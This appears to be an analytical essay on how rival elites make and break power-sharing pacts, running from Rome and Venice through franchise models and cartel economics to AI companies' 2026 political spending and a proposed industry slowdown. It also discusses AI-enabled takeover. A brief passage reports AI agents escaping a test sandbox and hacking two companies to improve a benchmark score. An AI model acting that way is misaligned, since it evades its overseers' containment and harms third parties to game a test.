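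In 88 BC a rival's allies took a command in the East away from the consul Sulla, and he marched his army on Rome to get it back. After a second civil war he became dictator and published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He later gave up power, but he had shown other ambitious generals that an army could take the city.

The next strongmen, Pompey, Crassus and Julius Caesar, made a pact around 60 BC to help one another get what the Senate had refused them. Pompey got land for his veterans, Crassus got better terms for the tax collectors he backed, and Caesar got a consulship and then a command in Gaul. Each had reason to fear both a plot between the other two and being left alone with just one of them. After Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, Pompey and Caesar still had armies, but there was no third partner to balance power between them.

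Caesar feared that his enemies would prosecute him as soon as he gave up his command, and Pompey would not disarm first. In December 50 BC the Senate voted by 370 to 22 that both should disarm. Almost the whole elite agreed, but the presiding consul dismissed the vote and nobody could enforce it. Caesar invaded Italy the next month, defeated Pompey and became dictator for life. After a group of senators killed him in 44 BC, three of his supporters, Octavian, Antony and Lepidus, formed another pact. Octavian removed Lepidus from power in 36 BC, defeated Antony in 31 BC and ruled alone as the emperor Augustus.

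On this account, competition among nobles destroyed the republic. The historian P. A. Brunt put more weight on the soldiers. Many were poor countrymen who wanted land when their service ended. The Senate repeatedly refused to provide it, so they looked to their generals for it. If Brunt is right, the nobles' agreement on keeping land from the poor did as much damage as their quarrels. Erich Gruen, in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974), doubts that the system was failing. He thinks its institutions still worked in the 50s BC and that an avoidable civil war brought them down.

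Brunt's explanation fits well with the contrast between Rome and Venice. No leading Venetian noble had an army that depended on him personally, and the state owned the most important galleys. For wars on land, Venice hired foreign captains and sent nobles to watch them. The Council of Ten had one of these captains, Carmagnola, executed in 1432 on suspicion of treason. Rome's nobles competed for the means to overthrow the state, though they competed no more fiercely than many Venetians did.

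### What a pact needs

These cases suggest that a pact lasts when its members are roughly equal in strength, expect to go on dealing with one another, and know that a loser will keep something worth having. A simple model of Colombia's alternating presidency shows how the three conditions work together. Suppose a term in office is worth 10 to a party and a term out of office is worth *x*. A party whose term is ending can hand over power or fight to keep it. A fight costs 5, and the party wins it with probability *p*. The winner holds office for ever and the loser gets nothing. If δ is the value of the next term compared with this one, handing over is worth

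(*x* + 10δ) / (1 − δ²)

and fighting is worth 10*p* / (1 − δ) − 5.

Let δ be 0.8. If a party would get nothing out of office, it will fight to stay in whenever its chance of winning is above 54 per cent. If it would keep half the posts, so that *x* is 5, it will fight only if its chance is above 82 per cent. A generous guarantee can therefore hold a pact together even when one side is much stronger. Caesar had no such guarantee, since he expected to face a hostile court once he gave up his army. Venetian nobles had a strong one, because their descendants kept their seats even if the family lost its money.

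The calculation assumes that the other party will give the office back when its own term ends. Suppose instead that there is only a 50 per cent chance of this each time, and that a party denied its turn gets nothing from then on. Handing over is now worth only about 13, even if the party is guaranteed half the posts for its first term out of office, so it will fight if its chance of winning is above 36 per cent. Even the weaker side may prefer to fight now, because it does not expect another chance.

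Rapid progress in AI could cause this loss of confidence. If AI ability doubles every year, a four-year term contains four doublings, and a rival has time to see a dangerous lead develop. If it doubles every month, the same term contains 48. Members of a pact could shorten each turn to four months to restore four doublings per turn, but courts and legislatures would struggle to keep up. Repeated dealings can therefore continue despite fast change only if the institutions that manage them also become much faster.

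Rough equality is even harder to preserve. Venetian nobles could see how many galleys a family controlled, and they had decades to respond when new families grew rich. AI companies may not stay equal for long, even if nobody cheats, because one may make a discovery the others miss. A pact could deal with this by requiring members to share every improved model with one another immediately. No member could then gain much of a lead unless it hid its best work, so the pact would need inspectors who could find hidden models and training runs.

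A pact's guarantees to the losers last only if the winner cannot revoke them. Half the seats in a legislature would do little to protect a party whose opponent controlled an army of loyal robots. Its own computing power or armed forces would protect it better, but a fixed stock of either would soon lose its value if the opponent's abilities kept doubling. The safest guarantee would grow with the winner's power. One example is a technical veto, built into every member's military AI, that lets any other member stop an attack. The members would have to install the veto before any of them pulled ahead, because a member with a decisive advantage would have no reason to accept it.

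## When rival elites seek public support

Elites who lose out under a pact can look for allies among the people it excludes. A faction that cannot win alone may offer outsiders the vote, legal rights or public goods such as clean water, which benefit everyone. Other factions may then have to match the offer, so a quarrel within the elite can give power to people who had none.

Britain's Reform Act of 1867 may be a weaker example than it looks. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives had helped defeat a Liberal bill that would have given more men the vote. They then formed a minority government and passed a more radical bill of their own, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and wanted to pass it on their own terms. They doubt that Disraeli expected the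 new voters to reward him at the polls. The Conservatives were strongest in the countryside, but their act enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and only 45 per cent in the counties, and they lost the next election.

An appeal to the public can also give one leader power over all other elites. In 1850 the conservative majority in the French assembly took the vote away from 2.8 million men, which gave President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte a popular cause to use against it. The constitution barred him from a second term. When he seized power in December 1851, he promised to restore the vote. Voters approved his coup by more than ten to one in the official count, and within a year he was emperor.

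### Why elites gave away the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute the extension of the vote to elites' fear of revolution. In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that sometimes has a chance to overthrow it. The rich could hand out money until the danger passes, but the poor know that the payments will then stop. Extending the vote solves this commitment problem by letting the poor set taxes themselves in every later year.

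In a simplified version, a poor person gets 5 in a normal year, 8 in a year when the rich share as much as they can, and 7 every year after a revolution. The poor have a chance to revolt in a fraction *q* of years, and a payoff next year counts for 0.8 of the same payoff now. If the rich share only in years when the poor can revolt, a poor person in such a year expects 8 now and an average of 5 + 3*q* in each later year. That is worth 28 + 12*q*, while a revolution is worth 35. Payments alone can therefore prevent a revolution only if *q* is at least 58 per cent. If chances to revolt are rarer than that, the rich have to give the poor the vote.

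A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to get the vote, because it threatens the rich so often that they can credibly promise to keep paying it. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Germany, which had the largest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe. Its rulers created a welfare state but kept parliament weak.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that an elite may share the vote even if nobody threatens it, because patronage benefits some of its members at the expense of others. Suppose a town has 100 people with $1 each, and only an elite of 50 can vote. For $100 the town could build sewers worth $3 to every resident. If one party promises the sewers, the other can use the same $100 to offer slightly more than $3 to each of 33 voters and win 33 to 17. The town then gets no sewers, and the other 17 voters get nothing. If all 100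 residents can vote, 33 bribes are no longer enough to win, so both parties promise sewers. The 33 lose almost nothing and the 17 gain $3 each. A member of the elite who does not know which group he will end up in therefore has good reason to support extending the vote.

In the full model, some of the elite lose from reform, but a majority can still favour it if the public good is valuable enough. Without a public good, the whole elite opposes reform, because new voters would only be more people to bribe.

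Lizzeri and Persico test this against British public spending. Poor relief fell from 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century, whereas one would expect it to rise after the first Reform Act in 1832 if the vote had mainly moved money from rich to poor. Excluding war spending, total government spending was no larger a share of the economy in 1890 than in 1790. But local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 to 41 per cent, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and paved roads.

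The cities badly needed them. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 and another 62,000 in 1848–49. The rich were at risk too, because epidemics spread from the east end of London to the west and killed people there, as the statistician William Farr observed in 1838. Voters also began to stick to a party after 1832. Before then, a man who had voted Tory at one election was almost as likely to vote Whig as Tory at the next, as one would expect if votes went to the highest bidder.

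This evidence counts against a simple version of the revolution theory but does not refute it. Direct taxes rose after 1870, and the legalisation of strikes after the 1867 reform probably raised wages, so workers may have made gains that do not appear in the figures for poor relief. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolt may have mattered alongside the motive they describe.

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that merchants and manufacturers who grow rich under an autocracy fear a ruler who can seize their property more than they fear the poor, so they demand political institutions that can restrain him. This theory fits the 1832 reform, which mainly gave the vote to the middle class, much better than the 1867 reform, which made workers the majority in every urban constituency. An essay on the history website Bunk rejects both this theory and the fear of sudden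 rebellion as explanations. It argues that the poor win democracy when economic change lets them disrupt the routines that make elites rich, for example through a strike in a coal-dependent economy.

Comparisons between countries favour fear of revolution as the explanation for reform. *Workers of the World, Unite!* studies Europe from 1820 to 1938 and measures the threat to each elite by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which reform at home is unlikely to have caused. It finds strong evidence that this threat led to reform, and some evidence that war did too. The evidence from Britain is more mixed. Aidt and Franck find that violence affected the election of 1831, which the reformers needed to win, but that MPs' votes on the bill responded to petitions, meetings and peaceful demonstrations.

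Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player, so in their model even a fully united elite shares power when it is frightened enough. If they are right, rivalry among elites has done less to spread power than competing politicians' speeches suggest.

### Democracies designed by the old elite

Elites who share power often limit what they give away. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo argue that outgoing rulers and their allies frequently design the democracy that replaces them. They may reserve seats for appointed legislators, grant themselves immunity from prosecution or require a very large majority for any change. *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, by Fearon and Francois, uses Albertus and Menaldo's data to count 77 transitions to democracy between 1946 and 2004. In 37 of them (48 per cent), the new democracy had a constitution from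 the autocratic period.

Albertus and Menaldo see South Africa as a similar case. The deal that ended apartheid guaranteed the outgoing National Party a place in government for five years, gave white minorities a veto over some local policies and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. More than two decades later, inequality was higher than when apartheid ended. They conclude that South Africa is not governed for the people. That seems too strong, because Black citizens gained the power to choose their government, and Albertus and Menaldo themselves blame some of the later failures on corruption in the new elite.

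Control of the army may protect an old elite more than a constitution does. Myanmar's generals wrote a constitution that left them in charge of the security ministries. The opposition won parliament in 2015 and could pass laws, but Fearon and Francois explain that it could not carry them out in areas the army controlled. In 2021 the army took back the rest of the government by force. An elite that gave everyone political rights but kept sole control of military AI could also take back power by force.

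### If factions no longer need workers and soldiers

Elites have wanted public support partly because they needed people to work and fight. AI could replace workers and soldiers, just as it could replace a ruler's helpers. The public would then have less to offer a faction and fewer ways to threaten it.

In the example of the rich and the poor, an army of loyal robots would make a revolution more likely to fail and so less valuable to the poor. If the value of a revolution fell from 7 a year to 6, the rich would have to concede the vote only if the threat of one arose in fewer than one year in six. Below 5.6, a single round of payments would always be enough to prevent a revolution, and below 5 the rich would not have to pay anything. A strike would also do little damage to an economy run by machines, and a government that fights with drones would not need to reward conscripts with the vote.

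The motive Lizzeri and Persico describe might persist, because it does not depend on the public being dangerous. Members of the elite who lose from patronage would still want a government that provides public goods. The Victorian rich needed sewers for the whole city because they could not keep its diseases out of their homes, but elites who can buy their own clean air, medicine and guards have less reason to pay for everyone else's. Fear of engineered viruses might still lead them to protect everyone, though they could do that without extending the vote.

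The owners in Ansell and Samuels's theory would still need protection from the state. The head of an AI company may want courts and a legislature that can stop a president from taking over the company. However, a legislature that represented only large owners could provide this protection, much as Venice's closed council protected its nobles.

Elections could continue even if they gave the public little power. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2014), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, show how competitive elections can arise purely from dealings among ruling elites, without representing voters or redistributing anything to them. Rival AI owners might keep elections as a way to decide whose turn it is to govern. But if the winner actually takes command of the army and its AI, factions still need people's votes even if they no longer need their labour. A faction short of votes then has to offer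 people something, unless it can ignore the result or easily change voters' minds.

### When opinion is cheap to shape

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what elites would do if AI made persuasion cheaper. In the model, the elite in power needs majority support for whichever of two policies it prefers, and that preference can change from year to year. The elite can spend money to shift public opinion, but each further percentage point costs more than the last.

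Suppose the policies are open and closed borders. Getting the policy it prefers is worth 4 to the elite, and moving opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*²/100. This year the elite wants closed borders and 70 per cent of the public agrees, but there is an even chance that it will want open borders next year. It would then have to move opinion by 20 points, which would cost 4, so it would gain nothing from the change. If it spends 1 now to lower support for closed borders to 60 per cent, it can change policy next year for only 1 and gain 3. An even chance of gaining 3 is worth 1.5, which is more than the 1 it spends now.

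A single elite that stays in power prefers a divided public, even when most people already agree with it, because it wants a majority that it can easily reverse. Kunievsky proves that such an elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets easier.

If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, each also has to consider what its rival will do. Suppose elite A leaves support for closed borders at 60 per cent, and elite B would gain 4 from reversing the majority next year. B can do so at a cost of 1. If A instead raises support to just over 70 per cent, a reversal would cost B more than 4, so B leaves the majority alone. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". Creating one is risky for A, which may want the opposite policy by then, but the protection from reversal gives A a reason to unite the public instead of dividing it.

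Cheaper persuasion makes the lock harder to achieve. If the cost falls to a quarter of its original level, A has to raise support to 90 per cent. If it falls below 16 per cent, B can profitably reverse even a unanimous public, so no lock is possible. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, very cheap persuasion leads public opinion back to an even split. Neither elite can stop the other from reversing its policy, so each prefers a public that it can easily win back on its next turn.

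In this model, rival elites compete by changing what people want and never have to give the public anything. The moderating effect of their competition disappears once persuasion becomes easy enough. The model assumes that only the elite in power can shape opinion and that its rival always gets a turn. In reality, an opposition with good AI could answer the government's messages, and citizens might learn to distrust both. A ruler might also use persuasion to keep the rival from returning to power. For example, if the public is evenly split over whether a president may ignore a court ruling, it is unlikely to unite against him when he does.

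### The AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms

Persuasion was still expensive in the November 2026 US congressional elections. Rival AI companies and investors funded opposing campaigns through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks, each with an arm for each party. Leading the Future favours light regulation, with one set of national rules in place of state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also made large donations. Public First favours stricter safeguards, and Anthropic is a major backer. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic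 also gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million, but that total counts donations, including those to groups that do not disclose their donors.

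More than a quarter of the $79 million went on a single Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without electing an opponent of regulation.

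The networks then became more cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

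The networks' money may not have caused these defeats, since Democrats won control of Congress and, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But the money did not reliably buy victories. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of what they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Some donors had already lost enthusiasm. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

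The split in the industry probably gave voters a little more choice than a united industry would have. Without Public First, Bores would have faced an $8 million attack with far less support, and other legislators might have decided AI laws were not worth the risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But voters in his district could have chosen a supporter of AI safety anyway, and most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats, where it was unlikely to affect who won. The ballot measures gave people a much more direct say over data centres than either network's candidates did.

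The split mostly changed who funded campaigns. Candidates who favoured regulation gained a wealthy sponsor, but much of its money came from a company that the regulation would cover. Voters could not always see who was paying. Bot Mutiny reports The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, an arrangement that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. If the two networks' donors agreed on a law that suited them both, such as one that kept out smaller competitors, voters could not count on either network to fund a campaign against it.

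## What makes cartels last or collapse

The donors behind the two AI networks would have to make a deal and keep it to agree on a law that suited them all. Rich rivals' ability to do this affects both kinds of takeover. AI companies might agree to slow down, or to cut off any member that tried to seize power, either of which would make a personal takeover harder. But they might also agree to run a country together.

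Cartels, in which competitors agree to limit competition on price, output or other terms, are the best-measured agreements of this kind. Their members are rich and distrust one another, and each could usually earn more for a while by breaking the agreement. Courts and competition authorities have recorded how hundreds of cartels worked and what ended them, a much larger record than we have for political pacts.

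### When keeping the deal pays

A cartel is a prisoner's dilemma that its members play again and again, so a firm that cheats today may pay for it later. Suppose a firm earns *K* in each period while everyone keeps the deal, *C* in the one period when it cheats before the others react, and *B* in every period after the deal has broken down. Let δ again be the weight on the next period. Keeping the deal for ever is worth *K* / (1 − δ), and cheating now is worth *C* + δ*B* / (1 − δ). A firm therefore keeps the deal if

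δ ≥ (*C* − *K*) / (*C* − *B*).

If *n* equal firms sell the same product and compete only on price, any of them can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the rest. *C* is then the entire monopoly profit, *K* is one *n*th of it, and *B* is zero because a price war wipes out everyone's profit. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of research on cartels, uses the same reasoning to explain why cartels with more members should in theory be harder to sustain.

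For four firms the threshold is 0.75. If the monopoly profit is 100 per period and δ is 0.95, keeping the deal is worth 500 to each firm and cheating is worth 100. But suppose there is some chance in each period that one firm wins permanently, for example by gaining a decisive advantage in AI, which ends the deal. If cheating does not affect who wins, this chance only makes future profits from the deal less likely.

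| Chance per period that one firm wins for good | Effective δ | Value of keeping the deal | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 500 | 100 |
| 10 per cent | 0.855 | 172 | 100 |
| 30 per cent | 0.665 | 75 | 100 |

The deal fails once the chance rises above about 21 per cent. In a race to build AI, however, cheating would probably affect who wins. If the final prize is worth 1,000 and cheating raises a firm's chance of winning it by 10 percentage points, cheating is worth 200. The deal then fails even in the 10 per cent case.

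Firms also have less reason to keep a deal with a partner that can no longer punish them. War cut German bromine producers off from their export markets, so they could not retaliate against the American company Dow. According to Levenstein and Suslow, Dow then began selling in regions that its agreement with the Germans had reserved for them.

### Cheating that nobody can see

In the calculation above, everyone notices cheating after one period. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that the hardest part of running a cartel is detecting secret price cuts. A seller can keep the official price and quietly offer some customers a discount. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount, it has a 63 per cent chance of hearing about at least one in 100, and will almost certainly hear about at least one in 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to charge small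 customers the agreed price and to cheat by offering discounts to large ones.

Otherwise a firm has to infer cheating from the customers it loses, some of whom would have left anyway. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20. A fair die would produce at least that many losses about one time in twelve, so the player can't be sure he was cheated. He could be sure if he lost 400 of 1,000 rounds, but a cartel may not be able to wait for that much evidence.

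Stigler thought the best way to stop cartel members from cheating was to fix each firm's share of the market, inspect everyone's output and make firms that sold too much compensate the others. Assigning each customer to one seller works almost as well. Both methods leave evidence for the competition authorities, so illegal cartels may have to use less effective methods.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel might survive even if its members could not see one another's output. If the market price falls below an agreed trigger, every member increases production for a fixed time, which keeps profits low, and then they resume the deal. Suppose the price falls below the trigger in 10 per cent of months when everyone is honest and in 40 per cent of months when somebody cheats, and each price war costs a firm 60. Cheating then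 adds 18 to a firm's expected losses, which deters any firm that would gain less than 18 by cheating. But even when everyone is honest, each firm loses an average of 6 a month to price wars.

In their model nobody ever cheats, and the firms know that a low price only means weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored the low price, each would have reason to cheat the next time. AI developers with an agreement to slow down would face a similar problem. A member's new AI model might be surprisingly good because the company secretly broke a limit on training, or because its researchers had a clever idea. If members restarted the race after every surprise, they would sometimes do so when nobody had cheated, but if they never restarted it, members could cheat safely.

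A boom can make a deal harder to keep even when the firms can observe everything. Levenstein and Suslow describe a 1986 model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner in which demand varies from one period to the next. During a boom, firms gain more by cheating, but the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal. If demand doubles for one period for the four firms with an effective δ of 0.855, cheating is worth 200 and keeping the deal is worth about 197, so the deal fails even though it was safe in normal times. The cartel can prevent this by lowering its price during the boom, which reduces the gain from cheating. If the firms expect the boom to last, future profits rise too and the problem goes away. A pact among AI developers might therefore be most at risk during a brief opportunity, such as a few months in which a new training method makes extra computing power unusually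 valuable.

### Railways out of Chicago

In 1879 the railways that carried grain from Chicago towards the Atlantic coast formed a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. Federal law did not yet ban such agreements, so the committee could work openly. It gave each railway a share of the traffic and circulated regular figures on what each had carried. A cartel ought to do well under these conditions, with only three or four main members who know a lot about one another's business.

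Yet the railways kept falling into rate wars, and grain brokers learned to store their grain in Chicago until the next one. Robert Porter, who co-developed the trigger-price model, studied these wars using the railways' records. Levenstein and Suslow consider the evidence fairly conclusive that the railways switched between cooperating and competing.

Economists disagree about why the rate wars happened. In Green and Porter's theory, they could be the punishments that held the cartel together. The economist Paul MacAvoy thought that the railways could not stop one another from cheating and that the cartel failed. Levenstein and Suslow are closer to MacAvoy. They count three periods of cooperation averaging 1.7 years, which makes this the least stable cartel among their case studies. They also argue that, in general, an actual price war is rarely a sign of success. Some historians think the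 railways' failure to control competition on their own explains why the federal government began to regulate them in 1887.

A railway cartel in the South had about fifteen members, and its periods of cooperation lasted three times as long on average. One possible reason is that the southern lines were less connected and so had fewer customers to take from one another.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

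Across the samples in the 2006 review, the average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Levenstein and Suslow also looked at case studies of nineteen industries, in which the average was 14 years but the median was six. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven years and a standard deviation of 5.8 years.

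| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by the authorities | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growing competition from outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Amnesty lets the first cartel member to confess avoid criminal punishment. This gives firms a new way to betray one another, but they use it selectively. The French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to fixing the price of methionine, an animal feed additive, after a large rival had refused to join and the cartel no longer had much effect. It did not mention its methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

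Cheating was common but seldom ended a cartel. In the older case studies, it ended fewer than one in ten periods of cooperation, while new competitors ended just over a third and failed bargaining about a quarter. In some other samples, internal conflict accounts for as many as 59 per cent of breakdowns, but that category includes both cheating and open disagreement. Members often disagreed about how to divide the market after conditions changed. Competition from outsiders could grow very suddenly. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned it soon afterwards.

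About a third of the 81 cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that had sold too much by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such a scheme were about a seventh as likely to break up from within, including through a member's application for amnesty, as those without one. Cartels that retaliated against members were about four times as likely to do so as those that didn't. Compensation and punishment may not have caused these differences, since members who already trust one another find it easier to agree on compensation, and a cartel may punish because it is already failing. But the pattern suggests that a pact needs a routine way to deal with small breaches.

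The study also offers some support for the formula. A cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to break up from within if one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Such a firm values money now much more than profits in five years. General interest rates made no clear difference in this sample, but Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, which examined over 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found more breakups when real interest rates were high.

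All these averages depend on which cartels researchers can find. Suppose that 60 of every 100 cartels collapse after one year and the other 40 last ten years, so the true average is 4.6 years. If the authorities catch one in twenty of the short-lived cartels and half of the long-lived ones, the average among those caught is 8.8 years. The bias can also go the other way, because the most successful cartels may never come to light. Stigler made this point about the many reports of cartels that collapsed through secret price-cutting. Tougher enforcement can also distort the figures. If it immediately destroys the weakest cartels, those caught afterwards will be older on average, even though cartels in general have become less stable.

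We therefore can't use these figures to estimate the chance that a new agreement among AI companies would last eight years. But they show that rivals can sometimes cooperate for a long time without a court to enforce the deal, and even when courts are trying to break it up.

### Small groups and large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a lawsuit costs $10 million and would protect an industry from $60 million in losses. If the industry has three companies of equal size, each saves $20 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole lawsuit. If there are thirty, each saves only $2 million and hopes that another will pay. Members of a small group can also see who hasn't contributed.

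If Olson is right, a few AI companies should be able to unite more easily than millions of citizens could, whether against a would-be ruler or against the citizens themselves.

There is little evidence that cartels with fewer members last longer. The number of members had no significant effect on how long the 81 international cartels lasted. In an older American sample, 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. The southern railways also fit this pattern.

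Part of the explanation may be that large groups can create organisations to do what small ones do informally. Cartels with many members usually relied on a trade association, which collected figures and settled disputes. In the 2011 study, active help from an association cut the risk of a breakup from within by nearly four-fifths, but it also made the authorities more likely to end the cartel. Very small groups may also not need a formal cartel, because two or three firms can keep prices high just by watching one another. Researchers would never count those groups.

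How equal firms are in size may matter as much as how many there are. A study of 151 British industries found that collusion was most common at moderate levels of concentration. One possible reason is that a highly concentrated industry often has one or two firms much larger than the rest, which the others find hard to discipline. A group of three AI companies might therefore be less stable than a group of six if one of the three were far ahead.

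### What this means for AI developers

The small number of frontier companies favours an agreement. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts three leading developers, or perhaps "three and a half". In the simple formula, three equal firms need a δ of only 0.67.

Large data centres help too, because a building that needs enormous numbers of chips and as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Members of a pact could count one another's data centres much as cartels check output. Frequent inspections also reduce what a cheat can gain. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that one of four firms wins for good. If the firms can detect cheating only once a year, the effective δ is 0.665 and the deal fails. If they inspect every three months, a cheat gains only three months' profit before the others react, and the quarterly δ is about 0.90, so the deal holds.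 Inspections would have to become more frequent if AI development sped up.

A data centre's size does not show how much progress its owner is making. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than twenty months. A company that made such an improvement in secret could get far more from the same data centre. Inspectors would therefore have to see what the computers were doing, and companies may refuse to show this to competitors who could copy their methods.

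New entrants are another problem. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models. Goldstein and Salib argue that other developers can match the best models about six months later at a fraction of the cost. If the leaders slowed down for a year, these followers could catch up or overtake them, as the Chinese vitamin producers did. The followers might slow down too, because they would have less to copy, but relying on that would be a large risk for the leaders.

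The chance to win outright may threaten an AI cartel more than anything else. A vitamin company that cheats can profit for a few years, but its rivals can then punish it with a price war. An AI company that gained a decisive advantage by cheating would never face that punishment. Even a company that does not want to rule anyone may cheat if it fears that another member will. Korinek and Vipra find it understandable that companies race for the lead if they expect astronomic rewards. Companies that expect AI to be a more ordinary product have much less reason to break a deal, so a pact might be easiest to keep while its members doubt that anyone can win outright.

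A pact to slow down, of the kind leading companies proposed in 2026, could also break antitrust law. Governments could permit and enforce the pact, so its members would have much less need to trust each other. They could also require a company that exceeded its training limit to compensate the other members, for example by giving them the same amount of computing time.

The cartel record suggests that the members would also try to keep others out. More than a third of the 81 international cartels took action against outsiders. Makers of organic peroxides agreed to buy up competitors, and makers of electrical carbon products refused to supply graphite to an East German company that undercut them. AI developers could similarly deny newcomers chips or computing power. They would have a respectable reason, since a slowdown that newcomers could ignore would achieve little. But they could then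 reserve membership for themselves, as Venice's council did, so it would be safer for an independent regulator to decide who may enter than for the companies to do so.

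## The AI companies' attempt in 2026 to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause its AI development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. By September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, had also spoken in favour of a slowdown. In early December the companies still had no common limit, no way to check compliance and no penalty for violations. Some of their customers had already sued them, alleging that they had made an illegal deal.

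### From an essay to a lawsuit

Anthropic made its offer in an essay on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the company disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, and became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause worldwide. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) sets out Anthropic's conditions. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic saw little point in stopping alone, since that would only put another company in the lead.

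In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatures from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

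They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

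Politicians disagreed about what should happen next. On 4 September, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a few days later that America could not pause because China would not.

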